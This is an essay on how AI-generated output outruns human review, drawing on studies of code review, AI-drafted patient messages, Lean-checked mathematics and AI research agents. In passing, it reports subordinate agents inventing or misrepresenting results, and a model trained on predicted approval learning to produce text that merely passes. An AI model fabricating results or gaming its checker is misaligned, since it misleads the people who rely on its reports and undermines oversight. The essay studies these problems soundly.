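Reviewers can use risk tiers to decide how much to check, but their time is still limited. Suppose a team writes five 200-claim reports a week, 3% of the claims are wrong, and its reviewers have time to source-check 400 random claims at a 77% detection rate. They catch about 9 of the 30 wrong claims and miss 21. If AI doubles the output to ten reports, the reviewers still catch about 9 wrong claims, but about 51 get through, almost two and a half times as many as before.

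### A company that doubled its code

Programmers usually submit changes as *pull requests*, sets of proposed edits that a colleague reviews before they become part of the product. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines a mid-sized software company. In June 2025, its chief technology officer set a target for engineers to double their merged (accepted) pull requests within a year with the help of AI. The study covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

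The company doubled its monthly pull requests per active developer in the tenth month. The average rose from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, a factor of 2.09. By then AI had written about 90% of pull requests, according to the company's own labels. Total volume grew 3.1 times while the number of reviewers grew only 1.5 times, so each reviewer's load roughly doubled. The median pull request also grew from 35 changed lines to 61.

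| Share of pull requests with | Before the target | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| At least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| Human approval without a comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| An automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

The percentages understate the change because the total grew so much. For every 100 pull requests the company handled before, 11 had no human review. It now handles about 310 in the same time, and about 99 of those have no human review, a ninefold increase. By the same rough arithmetic, pull requests with a written comment rose from 39 to 65, so people did not review less than before, but output rose faster.

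An approval without a comment may follow a careful reading that found nothing wrong, or no reading at all, and the record looks the same in both cases. The same is true when an accountant ticks a box to confirm a review.

Human review also became slower. Before the surge, the slowest tenth of pull requests that received a written comment took more than about 63 hours from start to finish. That threshold peaked near 114 hours and was still around 73 in 2026. Overall times recovered better, but only because the company let more changes skip human review, some through automatic approval.

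He and colleagues regard the company as an unusually favourable place to use AI, with no limits on tool budgets, so other firms may see smaller gains in output. But human code review has also become the bottleneck at the AI developer Anthropic, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*.

### Why steady merge and revert rates prove little

The company's usual indicators hardly moved. The share of pull requests that developers merged fell from 91% to 85%, which He and colleagues describe as essentially flat. The share that were reverts, which undo an earlier change, declined slightly, so a manager could easily conclude that quality had held steady.

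The merge rate can't support that conclusion, because it measures how often changes pass review, and the review had changed. If reviewers become more lenient, the rate stays high even when the code gets worse.

Reverts are better evidence because they happen after the merge. But a revert requires someone to notice a fault, trace it to a particular change, and undo that change rather than patch it. Undiscovered security holes don't lead to reverts, and neither does working code that the next programmer won't understand. Rapid growth in pull requests can also lower the share that are reverts even as the number of reverts rises. The researchers estimate that reverts per developer rose by a factor of 1.4 while all pull requests rose by a factor of 1.8.

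The researchers also checked whether AI-written pull requests led to more bug fixes. In the week after one was merged, its author opened a bug fix in the same repository 5.3 percentage points more often than after other pull requests. But the author also opened a new feature 4.8 points more often, which suggests a busier author more than a worse pull request. The remaining difference could easily be chance. The test was limited because the data did not show which files a fix touched, and it left out fixes by other people. Bug fixes per developer grew 2.6 times over the period, faster than pull requests as a whole, but the researchers could not tell whether the bugs were old or newly introduced by AI.

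He and colleagues claim only that these figures are evidence against a sudden drop in quality, and that seems right. The figures are compatible with a slow decline.

### When editing costs more than writing

Reading and correcting a draft can also take more time than the draft saves. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* describes a study of 146,000 online conversations between 10,105 patients and their primary care physicians, at a health system whose portal uses AI to draft replies. The researchers built a tool that compares AI drafts with real replies, and report that physicians may spend longer editing a draft than writing the message themselves.

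The study, however, measured workload by how much editing the physicians did, and the team has left timing them for future work. The claim about time is therefore an inference from the amount of text that needs changing. Tim Burdick, a family doctor and co-author, guesses that drafts help substantially when physicians have to edit less than 30% of the content, and that editing 75% may take more effort than starting from scratch. Physicians he works with say that drafts save them about a quarter of their time on shorter messages.

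The amount of editing is a poor guide to how much effort checking took. In one case, a 32-year-old woman on an acid reflux drug wrote about constant nausea, and the AI draft suggested that the medication might require changes to her diet. A physician replaced this with a question about whether she could be pregnant. The question takes seconds to type, but the work was in thinking of it. A draft that needs no changes also takes time to compare with the patient's chart, and counting edited words would miss that time.

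The researchers found that adapting the AI to each physician's writing style could reduce editing by 26%. They have not yet tested whether this reduces physicians' workload.

### What a Lean proof guarantees

AI laboratories also face a version of the capacity problem, but in mathematics they have the strongest mechanical check. Lean is a programming language for writing proofs. The author states a theorem in formal notation and proves it in a series of small steps. A compact program called the kernel checks whether each step follows from the axioms and what came before, and rejects the proof if any step does not. The kernel processes only the formal steps, so confident prose has no effect on the result.

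If Lean's kernel accepts a proof, the formal statement almost certainly follows from the axioms. A person still has to check that the formal statement matches the paper's claim. Suppose a paper claims to prove Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, but the formal version omits the requirement that the two numbers be prime. The formal version is then trivial, because every even number above 2 is the sum of two whole numbers, and Lean will accept a one-line proof of it.

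Anyone would spot that mistake, but a research theorem may rest on dozens of definitions, and a slip in one of them is much harder to see. Some of Lean's conventions also differ from ordinary usage. For example, subtracting 5 from 2 as natural numbers gives 0. A theorem can even be empty if its conditions contradict each other, because no object can meet them all.

The person's task is thus a source check, comparing the formal statement and its definitions with the theorem in the paper. They should also run the single Lean command that lists the axioms behind the proof, because an author can add axioms or leave a placeholder for a missing step.

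In August 2026 OpenAI released *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, a set of results from one of its models. According to noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* (2026), the document runs to 249 pages and each result comes with a formal proof. A mathematician who trusts the Lean kernel, the program that checks these proofs, can concentrate on the ten statements and the definitions they use, which is far less work than checking the full arguments.

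The formal statements need a careful reading because an AI model wrote them. In *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, thezvi quotes OpenAI's account that people prepared the manuscripts with the same model that had found the arguments, and the model then formalised them. The kernel checks the proof independently of the model, but nothing in that process independently checks the translation into formal language. If the model misunderstood the problem, both the manuscript and the formal version could contain the same mistake.

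Lean also can't detect a missing citation. Scientific American reports that the experts think two of the most exciting August results used ideas from recent papers without properly citing them. Both results had formal proofs, but someone who knew the literature still had to find the omission.

### The 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published a much larger batch from an unreleased model. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports 722 manuscripts in 372 families of related results, from an evaluation in which the model attempted about 4,000 problems. Each result took about as much computing power as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. At one week per manuscript, which is optimistic for research mathematics, one specialist would need nearly 14 years to check them all.

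About 42% of the main results in OpenAI's AI-written maths papers have a Lean formalisation, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026), and OpenAI plans to add more. The other results are claimed proofs, and OpenAI says some could contain errors. It publishes each correction as a new version and keeps the old versions public. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that OpenAI consulted an independent panel of mathematicians about how to release the work, but that the panel has not endorsed the findings.

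Corrections began within a day. On 7 October OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts after someone found a sign error in a proof, and revised 14 others. The withdrawals are why Techno-Science counts 719 manuscripts instead of 722. The 17 changes out of 722 are not an error rate, because some of the revisions only clarified conditions and experts had barely started reading.

OpenAI's earlier experience suggests caution about proofs without a formal check. In February, the company attempted ten research problems from the First Proof challenge and wrote in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that correctness was "hard to establish without expert review". After expert feedback, it considered at least five attempts likely to be correct. Another, which it had been confident about, turned out to be wrong, according to Digital Watch's *OpenAI model revises proof claim*.

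### Research papers that the original authors rejected

Experimental research has nothing like Lean's kernel, so experts have to judge its quality. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents the central questions of two unpublished machine learning papers. Each agent had six days, $3,000 to run the model (Claude Opus 4.8), and further computing credits for experiments. An author of each original paper then reviewed the agent's paper on the same question.

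The authors scored the finished papers for quality, clarity, significance and originality, using a form like the one for NeurIPS, a leading conference. The overall scores were 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

Their main objections concerned reasoning and design. One agent had tried a few ways to detect drops in a model's accuracy, found that none worked, and concluded that no method of that kind could. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed that paper, called this a "proof by example" fallacy. He also noticed that the main text and an appendix described different procedures for raising an alarm. David Africa objected to the other paper because the agent had trained the model on text full of words typical of a personality trait, then measured the trait by counting such words. These objections would hold even if every number in the papers matched the experiments.

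Another group, the research team, did the source check. They read the raw records of the agents' work, with some help from AI, and all the code the agents had saved. They found five cases in which a subordinate agent had invented or misrepresented a result. The main agent, which had instructions to double-check its subordinates, caught all five before the final draft. The team found no sign that the agents had hidden or falsified experiments, which they could not have established from the finished papers alone. But someone who read only the records might have missed how little the results proved.

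The agents also had AI reviewers, which never recommended acceptance in fifteen rounds of self-review. They raised many of the points that the human experts later made, mixed in with minor ones. But both papers were poor, so a program that rejects everything would have reached the same verdicts. Kirgis and colleagues say that they can't establish the reviewers' accuracy for this reason. They would need to test the reviewers on some good papers too.

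The study covered only two papers because each review took days and needed an expert on the exact question, which illustrates the capacity problem. Besides the small sample, the human reviewers knew that AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach to the question. A repeat of one experiment with a different model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had similar failures, and the team plans to test newer models.

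### When a laboratory rates its own progress

Laboratories also use AI to judge how much AI contributes to their work. Anthropic's index of how much of its research Claude leads relies on ratings from Anthropic's own models. Such an index needs an independent check in which people rate a random sample of the same tasks using the records of the work. If the people and the models both read only a summary, they could agree and both be wrong.

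Human opinions are not necessarily a better measure. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed the part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report on automated research and judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Some of the evidence came from a survey about how people used the model, and METR thought the results showed little about the overall level of risk. It criticised the survey's sample size and wording, and cited its own earlier research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions.

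### Ways to close the gap

An organisation with more output than its reviewers can read can start by automating every check that has a fixed answer. Software can test whether a proof is valid, whether a column adds up and whether a cited work exists. It can also increasingly rerun research. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes CORE-Bench, a benchmark in which an AI system must reproduce a published paper's results from its code and data. Success rose from roughly 20% in 2024 to near the maximum fifteen months later. Reproducing a result shows only that it comes from the code. The agents in Kirgis and colleagues' study supplied code that reproduced all their results, but their papers still failed.

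When a machine does the checking, people can spend their time confirming that what it checks matches the source record. In mathematics, they compare the formal statement with the theorem it is meant to express. In software, they check whether the tests cover what the customer needs, since a program can pass every test and still do the wrong thing.

The organisation can also produce less. The team with ten reports a week could go back to five, or write ten shorter ones. Managers who have just paid for an AI tool won't like this, and it means giving up work that might have been good, but it is the only option that reduces the number of claims to check. Burdick's comments suggest that producing less could suit patient messages, because he finds that longer drafts can include incorrect information. For software, he and colleagues recommend a milder version, in which a company sets targets for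 the coverage and depth of review as well as for output, and decides in advance which changes can go through without human review.

Another option is to publish everything and mark what nobody has checked. OpenAI does something similar when it releases Lean proofs for some results, warns about the others and keeps a public history of corrections. This suits research mathematics, where readers have the skill to check a proof and no one will act on it right away. It would be a bad way to write to patients, who can't check a dose themselves.

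Warnings also tend to get lost when other people repeat the claims. OpenAI claimed solutions to, or significant progress on, hundreds of open problems, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model*. The headline of ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Says Unreleased AI Model Has Solved 372 Maths Problems* (2026) counts each family of results as a solved problem and leaves out the article's warning that experts have not reviewed all the work. A mark next to each unchecked claim is more likely to survive copying than a general warning at the front.

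### Will automated checking be enough?

There is a good case for automated checking. Automated checkers don't get tired, and they can examine every claim in a document, which people rarely manage. They can also improve on human review without being perfect. The physicians in Biro's experiment missed two thirds of the planted errors, so a checker that missed one third would leave half as many. More kinds of work may also become checkable as models get better at translating proofs into Lean or writing tests for code. When the company in He and colleagues' study moved most of its review to AI, the expected rise in reverts did not occur.

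The opposing argument is that automation moves the problem to the checker. Someone still has to decide what the checker should look for, and in the audit of AI scribes the error rate depended heavily on that choice. A checker built on a similar model may miss the same errors as the writer. If developers train the writer to satisfy the checker, it may just learn to produce text that passes, as happened when researchers trained a small model on predicted human approval. He et al. point out that researchers have only begun to evaluate the AI reviewers that now replace human reviewers in software.

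Each argument is right about a different kind of work. Lean also moves the problem, because people still have to check the formal statement, but that is much less to check than the original proof, and everyone can use the same well-tested kernel. When an AI model reads a report and calls it accurate, people are left with the much vaguer question of how often it is right about similar reports. They can answer it by checking a sample of its verdicts against the sources, including claims it passed. If the checker does well, that work could cover thousands of later documents with similar text. An update to either the writer or the checker is a reason to measure again.
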